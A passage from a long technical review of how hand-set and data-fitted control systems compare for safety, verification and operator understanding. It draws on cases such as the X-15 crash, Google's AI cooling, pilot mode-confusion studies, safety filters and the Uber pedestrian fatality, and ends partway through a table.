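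Adams was killed. The arcing motor, not the adaptive gains, started this chain of events, and nobody had tested that motor for use at high altitude. Ground controllers saw signs of trouble but kept telling Adams that the flight looked good. Barshi and colleagues believe he could very likely have recovered the aircraft if the controllers had ended the mission in time. Adams's main attitude display could show two different kinds of information, and the evidence suggests that he misread it.

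The adaptive system contributed to the accident only at the end. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the aircraft had already come out of the spin when loads from the system's rapid oscillation destroyed it. They add that Adams would probably have prevented the oscillation if he had switched the MH-96 off when he took direct control, as the procedure required. According to NASA (2015), the oscillation kept the aircraft from recovering in pitch. Engineers knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain, but had considered this harmless.

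NASA's later review team found the cause of the oscillation with a mathematical technique that already existed when the X-15 was flying. Jeb Orr, a team member, said that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed this case. The accident therefore shows that engineers had accepted a known fault without working out what it could do in combination with other failures, not that self-adjusting gains are impossible to analyze.

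Dydek and colleagues, who worked at MIT and Boeing, argue that a modern adaptive controller would have prevented the crash. They simulated the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the two tail surfaces. In the simulation, the MH-96 lost control and their own controller completed the flight. This result depends heavily on the assumed fault. They chose it because it reproduced much of what happened, but the real disturbance ended before the spin, and the real aircraft came out of the spin while their simulated one never did. They also had no recorded data from the flight, whereas *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) drew on reconstructed flight data. Dydek and colleagues also claim that all of the X-15's roughly 200 flights would have been safe with modern controllers, which goes well beyond what one simulated failure can support.

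*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) identifies the accident as the only one in aerospace until then to have killed a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Few crewed vehicles had flown with such controllers, so that record is weak evidence about how safe they are in general.

For its Space Launch System, a large rocket for crewed missions, NASA engineers designed a simple adaptive rule that adjusts an otherwise fixed-gain controller. The rule makes the controller react more strongly when the rocket strays too far from its intended orientation, and less strongly when unwanted oscillations appear. The engineers tied the rule directly to classical stability margins, and in 2013 they tested it on an F/A-18 jet that flew more than 100 trajectories like the rocket's.

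### Frozen models and planned updates

A regulator approves a system based on evidence about a particular version of it. If a medical device analyses thousands of patients' scans without a serious error and the maker then retrains the model, the clean record applies only to the old version. If the model keeps learning in each hospital, the regulator would also have to consider many versions that nobody has tested. Freezing the weights at approval avoids this problem and lets an investigator run the same version again after an accident.

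A model with frozen parameters may become less accurate when conditions change, for example if a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating different patients. If every correction needs a new application, the maker has a reason to leave a known weakness in place.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, offers a compromise called a predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan together with the device, and the FDA reviews both. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should contain

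- a description of the changes the maker intends to make;
- the method for developing, validating and introducing them;
- an assessment of their impact.

The maker can then carry out the changes described in the plan without a new application for each one. Other changes may still need a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

The plan should include "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated", according to an FDA draft on medical devices in general quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, so it does not give general permission to keep training. The part that describes the method covers how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and install the update, according to an earlier edition of the FDA guidance. Under that edition, each planned change should also be traceable to the method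 that applies to it. RegDesk, which helps device makers with regulation, explains that under an earlier FDA text the plan should state whether software will install a change automatically or a person will have to review it or take some other action.

Suppose a maker plans to retrain its seizure-detection model whenever a hospital introduces a new type of recorder. The plan could require the retrained model to get at least as many of 1,000 stored test cases right as the approved version. The approved version is right in 90% of the 900 adult cases and 90% of the 100 child cases, or 900 in all. The retrained version is right in 93% of the adult cases but only 75% of the child cases, or 837 + 75 = 912 in all. It passes, although its error rate for children has risen from 10% to 25%. A separate minimum for each group would have stopped the update, but only if the maker had thought to list children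 as a group before the device was approved.

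## Do operators understand what the system will do?

A controller that works well can hide a fault from the operator. Suppose the tank's valve can add at most 5 cm of water per step, and a PID controller uses 2 cm of that to replace water lost through a leak. The leak then grows by 1 cm per step each day. The integral term opens the valve further to compensate, so the gauge still shows the level at the mark. After three days the valve is fully open. After four, the tank loses 1 cm at every step, and the operator has to deal with a leak that began growing four days earlier.

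The designer can work this out in advance from the formula, the valve's limit and the size of the leak. Operators have to rely on their training, their experience and whatever the control room displays. In this case, a display of the valve's position would have helped them more than the formula. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) warned in *Ironies of Automation* that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in this way until it is too late to control.

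### Pilots and the flight management system

An airliner's flight management system steers the aircraft automatically. Pilots can type in a whole flight path on a keyboard unit for the system to follow, or set single targets, such as a heading or an altitude, on a separate panel. Each way of flying is called a mode. The system also changes modes on its own, for example when the aircraft reaches its target altitude. If a pilot sets a climb so steep that the speed leaves its target range, the system switches to a mode that protects the speed, and the rate of climb can change sharply without the crew doing anything.

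Mode confusion means losing track of which mode is active or what it will do. Suppose the tank has two modes. In "fill" mode, the number an operator enters is the filling rate in centimetres per step, and in "hold" mode it is the level to maintain in centimetres. The controller switches from "fill" to "hold" when the level reaches 50 cm. If an operator enters 2 to slow the filling just after the switch, the controller will drain the tank to 2 cm. This can happen even though both rules are simple and the operator knows them by heart.

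Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied how well pilots understood the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300. They first sent a survey to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. About two-thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. These shares may be too high because only 15% of the pilots replied, and those who had been surprised had more reason to do so.

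The pilots also described particular incidents. Thirty-eight reports were about how the system calculates and flies a descent, 28 were about mode changes the crew had not commanded, and 54 were about rejected data entries. Three slightly different versions of the software were in use at the time, and an entry format that worked in one could fail in another.

In one incident, the aircraft's computer followed its rules throughout, but the crew had not changed the cruise altitude in it after air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000 ft instead of the planned 31,000 ft. When the aircraft reached the point where its descent should have begun, it stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots. By the time the pilots found the cause and started the descent, the aircraft was well above its planned path. The system then took the aircraft down at 6,000 ft per minute to get back to the path,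 which set off an alert at air traffic control and brought the aircraft to its maximum speed.

Sarter and Woods next watched ten crews in training. The pilots soon learned recipes for standard tasks, but even in the last sessions many could not predict what the system would do in an unfamiliar situation. Some could describe how the automatic throttle behaves during a normal take-off but had trouble applying that knowledge to an aborted one.

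For a more direct test, the researchers had 20 pilots fly a one-hour simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen of them had flown aircraft with this kind of cockpit for about 1,000 hours on average, and the other six were finishing their training. Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. The questions about less usual situations went much worse:

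| Question | Answers from the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| How would you abort the take-off at 40 knots? | 4 included the necessary step of disconnecting the automatic throttle |
| Which throttle modes will the display show during take-off? | 5 named both, 12 named one, 3 named neither |
| When does the mode for breaking off a landing become available? | 5 knew the altitude |
| How can you leave the automatic approach mode once the aircraft is following the landing beams? | 3 knew all three methods, 7 knew none |

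The first question matters because the automatic throttle sets take-off thrust until the aircraft reaches 64 knots. If a pilot pulls the levers back before then without disconnecting the automatic throttle, the levers move forward again. Sixteen pilots left out this step. Three of them remembered it when the researchers asked, and two said they would hold the levers back by hand to be safe. Of the four who got it right, one did not know why the step was necessary.

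The pilots only described what they would do, whereas a pilot with a hand on the levers might feel them move. Sarter and Woods doubted that this would be enough, because a pilot who does not expect the levers to move has no reason to hold them. The count for the approach mode is also uncertain. The results section lists seven pilots who mixed a working method with one that would have failed, but the discussion section says 14 pilots suggested a useless method.

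Experience made a major difference in only three of the tasks, though it did teach pilots which mode suited which situation. In one low-altitude task, 13 of the 14 experienced pilots used the quick panel controls, while five of the six new pilots started typing into the keyboard unit. But pilots who rely on a few familiar methods may never discover what they don't know about the others. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suspect that many pilots overestimate their knowledge, but their evidence is weak because it compares one group's survey answers with another group's performance in the simulator.

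The displays were part of the problem. The researchers simulated the loss of the radio beam that guides an aircraft to the runway during the final descent. On the main display, the only sign was that some symbols disappeared, and some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display.

People designed all the logic in this system, and its designers could have answered every question in the table. These pilots had also trained on the system they were asked about, unlike the 737 MAX crews who had never heard of MCAS. A complete set of hand-written rules helps operators only if they know which rule currently applies and can recall it in time.

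### Taking over without practice

Bainbridge argued that designers who automate a plant leave operators the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. These are usually watching for faults and taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over is harder because the plant is probably already behaving abnormally, so the operator needs more skill than usual, but automation has removed the daily practice that would maintain that skill.

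She cited studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while beginners made it oscillate around the target. An expert who has only watched the process for months may perform like a beginner. Corrections that are too large make the tank's level overshoot the target, just as too high a gain does, and the operator can't easily tell whether the valve is faulty or the corrections are too large.

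Operators also lose touch with the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over from an automatic controller in an emergency doesn't have time to do this.

Watching for rare faults is also hard. According to the studies Bainbridge relied on, even a highly motivated person can't effectively monitor a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect the faults instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

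Bainbridge's most general objection is that engineers install a computer because it decides faster or better than a person, and then ask a person to confirm that it is deciding correctly. She called this an "impossible task". She argued that if people must check the details, the computer has to work at a speed they can follow and use methods and criteria they understand, even if another method would be technically more efficient.

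Bainbridge's paper is a short argument built on other people's studies, and it doesn't measure how often these problems occur. Her proposals included letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them a simulator. She concluded that the most reliable automation may need the most spending on training, because operators so rarely have to intervene. Nearly thirty years later, *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) looked for the same problems in case studies from three fields.

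Operators may also refuse to let the automation run. As in the plants with controllers left in manual, the night shift at an automated plant Bainbridge knew of switched the process to manual unless managers were present. She connected this to skill, since operators who stay in practice know they can take over, and their job remains more than watching.

These arguments apply whether a controller's parameters were set by hand or fitted to data. An operator's skill can fade just as much when a PID loop is in control as when a neural network is. But a neural network makes it harder to meet her condition that operators should be able to follow the computer's methods.

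### Google's data-centre cooling

Google's data centres use neural networks to help decide how to run their fans, pumps and other cooling equipment. In 2016, Google and the AI laboratory DeepMind built a first version that only made recommendations, which managers could apply or ignore. DeepMind announced that the system had cut the cooling bill by 40%, and MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) gives a similar figure for energy savings in those cooling systems.

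*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) gives the company's account of what happened next. Operators said that the recommendations had taught them some better practices but took too much effort and supervision to carry out. They asked whether the system could achieve similar savings without manual work, and Google gave it direct control at several data centres.

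Every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature, and the system picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use among those that meet its safety limits. Training fits the networks' weights to data, while people set the goal and many of the limits. If an operator asks why the system chose a setting, the answer is always that the networks predicted it would use the least energy of the permitted options. Because this answer is the same for every choice, the operator learns little from it about any particular one.

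Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. Before acting, the system discards any option in which it has low confidence and checks the rest against limits that the operators defined. The local control system at the data centre then checks the instructions against its own limits. The AI system stays in constant contact with the plant and monitors it for violations. After a violation, the system automatically goes to a neutral state, with a gradual transfer. Conventional rules serve as a backup, and operators can override the system or leave AI control at any time.

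With these safeguards, operators can know a good deal about the plant without understanding the networks. If the tank's operators had set limits of 45 and 55 cm, they would know where the controller would try to keep the level, even if they couldn't predict its next command. They would still need to know whether the limits were right, and the safeguards can't catch a poor choice by the controller that stays within those limits. Handing over to conventional rules also avoids part of Bainbridge's problem, because nobody has to start working the pumps by hand. But somebody has to understand those rules well enough to tell whether they are working, perhaps after months of disuse.

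Compared with past performance, the energy needed for each unit of cooling was 12% lower when direct control launched and about 30% lower nine months later. For safety, Google had kept the system within a narrower range of settings than it might have used, so the drop in savings from 40% to 30% doesn't show that people did better than the machine. The two figures may also cover different plants. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement over the nine months to the growth in training data from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million. Their graph shows savings and data increasing together, but it can't separate the effect of the data from that of other changes in those months. All these figures come from Google.

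The operators' comments are the account's best evidence of what they understood. They learned from the recommendations to spread the cooling load over more equipment. This saves energy, probably because a fan's power rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so two fans at half speed can move about as much air as one at full speed while using a quarter of the power. An operator who knows this can apply it elsewhere without the network.

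Direct control produced choices that surprised the operators. Dan Fuenffinger, who had worked with the system extensively, described how it used winter weather to make the water colder than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling inside the data centre. He could explain the tactic after seeing it, but operators also need to predict what the system will do. Gamble and Gao don't report whether anyone could say in advance when the system would use this tactic, or when it would be a bad idea. They also don't describe any choice that operators couldn't explain, though a company announcement is unlikely to include one.

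The same companies later tested learned control in buildings that Google did not run. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports live experiments with Trane Technologies, a provider of building-management systems, at two sites. The controller cut energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the sites as a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building, and describes the work as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. It doesn't count Google's data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, because their system may be a form of predictive control. That possibility is consistent with Gamble and Gao's description, in which networks make predictions and a separate step chooses the action.

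In the Trane experiments, the designers changed the controller's objective partly to suit the people who ran the buildings. Reinforcement learning often uses a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With a factor of 0.9 per step, a plant that uses 100 kWh in each of three steps scores 100 + 90 + 81 = 271, although the meter shows 300. The designers instead added up the energy over a fixed period without discounting, which facility managers found easier to reason about. The network remained as complex as before, but this change met part of Bainbridge's condition, since managers could follow the criterion even if they couldn't follow the method.

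### Does seeing the model help?

Operators might understand a fitted system better if its parameters were few and visible. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. They estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model, a weighted sum of an apartment's features. The fitted weight for a bathroom, for example, was $350,000.

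In the first two experiments, the researchers divided most of the participants into four groups. Two groups had a model that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other two had a model that used eight. In each pair, only one group could see the weights. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and the model's rounded price was the same in all four groups, with one exception. Differences between the groups therefore came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

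For each apartment, participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, and finally gave their own estimate of the price. People who could see the two-feature model were clearly the best at guessing its output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model did, and both groups' estimates for ordinary apartments would have been more accurate if they had accepted the model's price.

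To test whether people noticed mistakes, the researchers included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the layout, so the two extra bathrooms raised its price by $700,000 and made it far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected the price less than people who couldn't, although seeing the bathroom weight might be expected to help them spot the mistake.

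| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Effect of visible weights on correcting the three-bathroom price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | Smaller corrections |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match typical US prices | Smaller corrections |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants estimated every price before they first saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some participants saw a warning about the unusual layout | Smaller corrections without the warning, no significant difference with it |

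The researchers think that the visible weights distracted people from the apartment itself. The fourth experiment supports this, because a warning that directed attention back to the layout largely removed the disadvantage. In the first two experiments, people who correctly guessed the model's high price may also have stuck too closely to that number. But nobody had to guess the model's output in the fourth experiment, and people who saw the weights still did worse.

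People who couldn't see the model's weights looked at the odd apartment and arrived at better prices, and they seem to have benefited from misunderstanding the model. They guessed that the model's price would be lower than it was, apparently because they assumed that the model took the layout into account.

The visible weights did help the researchers, who designed the trap after reading the model and seeing that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. Someone with time to study a model can use its weights to find out where it will fail. A warning that the present case is unusual may be more helpful to users who have to judge one case after another. Asking them for their own estimate first, as in the third experiment, may also help.

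These participants were not trained operators, and they earned between $1 and $2.50 for estimating prices that had no consequences for them. A pilot or a doctor might respond differently. A similar test with doctors could show whether a points table like 2HELPS2B helps them notice when the table doesn't fit a patient.

### A small power to adjust

Operators may accept a system for reasons that have little to do with understanding it. In experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, many people stopped using a forecasting formula after seeing it make mistakes, even if they had also seen it outperform a person. Their later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), tested whether people would be more willing to use a formula if they could change its output.

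In the first of three studies, 288 people predicted high school students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test. They had nine facts about each student and could use a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Accurate forecasts earned a bonus of up to $5, and an average error of 17.5 percentiles would have earned $2.

One group had to choose between the model's unchanged forecasts and their own. A second group could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and a third could replace 10 of its 20 forecasts. A fourth group saw all the forecasts and could use them as they liked. People were considerably more willing to choose the model if they could modify its output, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result.

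In the second study, the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference, so people seem to have cared more about having some control than about how much they had. In the third, people who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied, more likely to believe that the model forecast better than they did, and more likely to choose it again. After getting feedback on their results, those with tight limits on their adjustments made better forecasts than those without limits.

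None of this required them to learn how the model worked. Being able to adjust a model can therefore increase trust without improving understanding, which is useful if the model deserves the trust and risky if it doesn't. The override in Google's data centres may have a similar effect on operators, though nobody in these studies was supervising a plant. For the same reason, the designers of a system like ACAS X can't tell from pilots' acceptance of its advice whether the pilots could predict it.

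### The missing comparison

It is still unclear whether operators understand hand-set controllers better than fitted ones. Sarter and Woods studied only hand-designed logic, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used only fitted models. Google's operators had experience with both conventional rules and learned control, but Gamble and Gao report their comments and no test scores. The X-15 programme came closer to a direct comparison, but the pilot who compared its conventional and self-adjusting gains rated the aircraft's handling rather than his ability to predict the controller.

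The tank could be used for a fairer test. The controller with K = 1 and the two-neuron network give the same command for every error, so operators who see only the level gauge would do equally well with either. Researchers could show some operators the formula and others the network's weights, install a stronger valve without telling anyone, and ask what the level will do next. In a second round, they could compare a hand-set and a fitted controller that behave differently, giving operators the same displays and the same amount of practice with both. Without the first round, researchers could not tell whether a difference in the second came from the controllers' behaviour or from what the operators had been shown.

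## Can hand-set and fitted parts be combined?

Many of the systems described above mix the two kinds of parameter. For example, the quadrotor's policy was trained with a hand-set reward, and Google's cooling networks work within limits that operators define. When engineers choose which parts of a controller to fit and which to write by hand, they also determine which parts people can read and what a proof can cover.

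Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, review controllers for heating and ventilation. They sort the learned ones by where they attach to an ordinary PID loop:

| What the learned part outputs | What is left of the PID loop | What it needs from the building |
|---|---|---|
| New gains | The whole formula | Permission to change the gains |
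| A new target temperature | The whole loop, which holds that target | Permission to change the target |
| A planned path for the temperature, worked out with a predictive controller | The loop, which follows the path | A calibrated model, and forecasts of weather and prices |
| Direct commands to valves and fans | Nothing, though a layer that enforces limits usually remains | Full control of the equipment |

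The savings reported in the review can't show which option is best. For reinforcement learning alone, they range from 5–12% of heating energy in one study to 20–70% of energy cost in another. The studies used different baselines, and many took place only in simulation. An earlier survey cited in the review found that just 11% of such studies had applied their controller in a real building.

### Fitted gains in a PID formula

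A relay autotuner automates the test that Ziegler and Nichols did by hand. It temporarily replaces the PID formula with a switch that gives one fixed command when the measurement is below the target and the opposite command when it is above. Most industrial loops then oscillate at about the frequency at which too high a gain would make them unstable.

With b = 1, a switch that adds or removes 1 cm of water makes the tank's level alternate between two values 1 cm apart, such as 0.3 cm below the mark and 0.7 cm above it. The command swings by 1 to either side of its midpoint, and the error swings by 0.5. The tank's ultimate gain is the ratio of these swings, 1 / 0.5 = 2.

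In a process that responds more smoothly, the measurement follows something close to a sine wave while the command jumps between two values. The main sine wave in such a command is 4/π times as high as the command itself, so the autotuner includes this factor. If a valve switches by 2% either way and the temperature swings by 0.25 degrees either way, then

ultimate gain ≈ (4/π) × 2 / 0.25 ≈ 10

The autotuner also measures the period and calculates the three settings using a rule such as Ziegler–Nichols. The engineer can keep the oscillation small by choosing a small switching amplitude, whereas raising the gain by hand can make the oscillation grow.

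According to Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues, autotuning saves a lot of commissioning time, but the plant has to be steady and in typical conditions when the test starts. An autotuner also can't compensate for changes in the plant between tuning sessions.

Bayesian optimisation suits cases where each trial takes a lot of time or money. After every trial, a program fits a statistical model that predicts the score for untried gains and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then tries a gain whose predicted score is high or very uncertain. A simplified version works for the tank, where gains of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 scored −181, −162 and −171. A parabola through the three points peaks at 0.64, close to the best gain of 0.62, so the program doesn't have to test every value in between.

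An engineer can check a fitted gain of 0.64 the same way as a hand-set one. With b = 1, the valve could become about three times as strong before the loop failed. The formula stays readable and stability proofs still apply, but an auditor needs the scoring rule and a record of the trials to explain why the gain is 0.64.

A learned program can also keep adjusting the gains while the plant runs. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a study of a chemical reactor whose catalyst changed over time. PID controllers with fixed gains left lasting errors, while a learned tuner that adapted the gains removed them. The study did not compare the tuner with gain scheduling, leaving that to future work, so the improvement may come from changing the gains during operation rather than from learning how to change them.

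The review suggests confining such a tuner to a set of gains that keep the loop stable. As the drone settings showed, separate limits for each gain may not be enough. In loops more complex than the tank's, switching rapidly between gains can also cause instability, even if each gain would be stable on its own. The tuner in the review's formula reduces this risk by changing the gains only once per tuning episode.

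### A fitted model with hand-set limits

In model predictive control, people set the objective by hand and fit only the model of the plant to data. At every step, the controller uses the model to simulate possible sequences of commands. It picks the sequence that best meets the objective while respecting all the limits, carries out the first command, measures the result and plans again.

Suppose the tank is at the mark and overflows 1 cm above it. The valve can add at most 5 cm per step, and a cleaning cycle will take out 8 cm in the step after next. The tank's proportional controller does nothing until it measures an error, so the level falls by 8 cm. A predictive controller can add some water in advance. If it adds x cm now and 5 cm during the cleaning, the level is first x cm too high and then 3 − x cm too low. With equal penalties for squared errors, the cost is

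x² + (3 − x)²

The cost is lowest at x = 1.5, but that would make the tank overflow. The controller therefore adds 1 cm, and the level later falls only 2 cm below the mark. An engineer can read the overflow limit, the costs and the planned levels, and can change the limit without refitting anything.

To add 1 cm, the controller needs a value for the valve's strength, b. Suppose a fit to old data gives b = 0.8, but the real value is 1.2. The controller sends a command of 1/0.8 = 1.25, which adds 1.5 cm, and the tank overflows even though the planned level was within the limit. If the engineer knows that b lies between 0.8 and 1.2, the controller can instead choose a command that is safe for every value in that range. The largest such command is 1/1.2 = 0.83, which adds between 0.67 and 1 cm.

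A proof for a predictive controller therefore needs a bound on how wrong the fitted model can be. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (El Mabsout, 2022) says that verification requires a sufficiently accurate model, and that for many complex systems nobody yet knows how to define one. A bound is fairly easy to state for a model of one valve but hard for a neural network that predicts the behavior of a whole building.

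An optimiser can make a fitted model's errors more harmful. If the model wrongly predicts that an unusual combination of settings uses almost no energy, the optimiser will choose that combination. Google's cooling system reduces this risk by discarding options in which it has low confidence.

Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues report that one predictive controller with a fitted model cut heating energy by about 12% while changing temperatures by less than 0.5 °C. They also describe a learned policy that matched an ideal predictive controller's temperature control in simulation but used 29% more energy. Over a two-month cooling season in a real building, the same kind of policy controlled temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller without using more energy. These results suggest that hand-written rules are too weak a baseline for judging a learned policy when a predictive controller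 is also an option.

### A learned policy behind a safety filter

In run-time assurance, a learned policy runs a machine while a simpler, hand-written part checks its commands. One version, the Simplex design, adds a second controller that performs less well but that engineers have verified. A monitor switches from the learned policy to the verified controller before the machine reaches a state from which the verified controller could not keep it safe.

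Suppose a vehicle is heading for a wall at 4 m/s and the verified controller brakes at 2 m/s². The vehicle needs 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 m to stop. But if the monitor checks ten times per second, the policy might accelerate at 2 m/s² until the next check. The vehicle would cover 0.41 m in that time, reach 4.2 m/s and then need 4.41 m to stop, so the monitor has to take over when the wall is still 4.82 m away.

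A control barrier function limits the policy gradually instead of replacing it. The engineer chooses a quantity h that is positive when the machine is safe, such as the distance to the wall, and sets a coefficient α. The filter then allows only commands for which

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

A vehicle driving towards the wall at speed v reduces the distance at the rate v, so v may be at most α times the distance. If α is 0.5 per second, the speed limit is 2 m/s at 4 m from the wall and 0.5 m/s at 1 m. If the policy's command at 4 m is 1.5 m/s, the filter leaves it unchanged, and if the command is 3 m/s, the filter reduces it to 2 m/s. A vehicle that starts 4 m away and always drives at the limit is 4e^(−0.5t) metres from the wall after t seconds. This distance is about 1.5 m after two seconds and never reaches zero.

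This proof covers any policy, however many weights it has, but it depends on the sensor and the vehicle. If the sensor always overstates the distance by 3 m, the filter lets the vehicle hit the wall at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 m/s. The formula also assumes that the vehicle reaches the permitted speed at once. On ice, where the brakes might manage only 0.4 m/s², a vehicle travelling at 2 m/s needs 5 m to stop but has only 4 m. A designer can include the braking distance in h, but then has to know how badly the brakes might perform.

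Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a learned ventilation controller with a filter, a hand-written rule that overrides any command that would push carbon dioxide above 1,000 parts per million. They write that this guarantees that the ventilation requirement is met whatever the learned policy does, but that is true only if the system can bring in enough fresh air in time. In another installation in the same review, hand-written rules opened the damper fully above 900 parts per million, and carbon dioxide still briefly reached 1,046.

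A filter can also interfere with training. In an energy-storage system covered by the review, a low-level controller changed any command that broke the storage limits. This enforced the limits but gave the learning program too little feedback about which commands were unacceptable, so the designers added penalties to the reward. Even a perfect filter protects only against the danger it was designed to prevent; for example, a policy that parks the vehicle permanently satisfies the wall condition.

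### Searching for something people can check

Engineers can also use a neural network during the design and then leave it out of the finished controller. VIPER, a method from 2018, turns a trained network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. If the tree is fitted only to the network's past decisions, a small mistake can lead it into situations those decisions don't cover. VIPER therefore runs the tree, records the situations it reaches, gets the network's action for each one, and fits the tree again. It gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would do more harm.

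For the tank, a tree might copy the network's rule u = e with just four commands:

| Error | Command |
|---|---|
| −8 to −4 cm | −6 |
| −4 to 0 cm | −2 |
| 0 to 4 cm | 2 |
| 4 to 8 cm | 6 |

With b = 1, anyone can prove from these four cases that an error of up to 8 cm shrinks to at most 2 cm in one step and stays within that range. But the tree is less accurate than the network. If the level starts 1 cm off, the tree makes it alternate forever between 1 cm too low and 1 cm too high. A tree with more questions would be more accurate but harder to read.

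*NNSynth* (Sun and Shoukry, 2021) uses a neural network to speed up the search for a controller that meets a stated requirement, such as reaching a goal without hitting an obstacle. The method divides the possible states into cells and checks only commands close to the ones the network suggests. Dynamic programming, the method behind the ACAS X tables, then picks the best command for each cell. If the resulting controller isn't good enough, the program trains a network to copy it, improves that network and repeats the search. On systems with many variables, this was over 50 times faster than earlier methods, and in some cases over 100 times.

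The finished controller is a table of cells and commands, with a calculated probability of meeting the requirement. That probability is an average over all starting cells, and it depends on a plant model that comes partly from data. A controller that always succeeds from 95 of 100 cells and always fails from the other five would meet a 95% threshold, so an engineer should also check the probability for each starting cell.

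Google used a broader kind of search to find a rule for its data centres. In its AlphaEvolve system, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. Google applied an early version of AlphaEvolve to Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines. A machine can run out of memory while many of its processors are idle, or the other way round, and the leftover capacity is wasted.

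The rule that AlphaEvolve found fits on a few lines. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 GB of memory:

| Machine | Free processors | Free memory | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
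| A | 4 | 8 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| B | 4 | 40 GB | 0.5 | 0.1 | −5.8 |
| C | 20 | 40 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |

The two ratios penalise B, where the job would use up half of the free processors but little of the memory. The other two terms favour C over A because C has more room. A reader can work this out from the formula alone, although the program calls c and m "residuals", which normally means what is left over. The formula doesn't show why the four terms should have equal weight. To find out, an auditor would have to examine the simulator and the records of past jobs that Google used to score the candidates.

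Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the rule had been in use for over a year and continuously recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google had first tested the rule on recent workloads not used in the search, and its own measurements after the rollout confirmed the simulated gain.

Google chose the rule over a policy trained with deep reinforcement learning, saying that the rule performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. It gave no results for the rejected policy, so outsiders can't check how the two compare in performance. Borg first works out which machines can run a job, and the rule only ranks those, so a bad score could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to an unsuitable machine.

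### How classification and hand-set rules failed together

On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed what the system had computed in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The board found that the sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian.

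The investigators don't explain how Uber built the classifier, though developers normally fit such classifiers to labelled examples. They do describe the rules that used its output:

- When an object's classification changed, the system ignored its earlier positions in predicting its path.
- The system assigned vehicles and bicycles a likely goal, such as following their lane. It assigned none to an object classed as "other" and treated it as stationary.
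- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no assigned goal either. The system could predict a crossing from the person's measured speed, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

This is how the classifications met the rules:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
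| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

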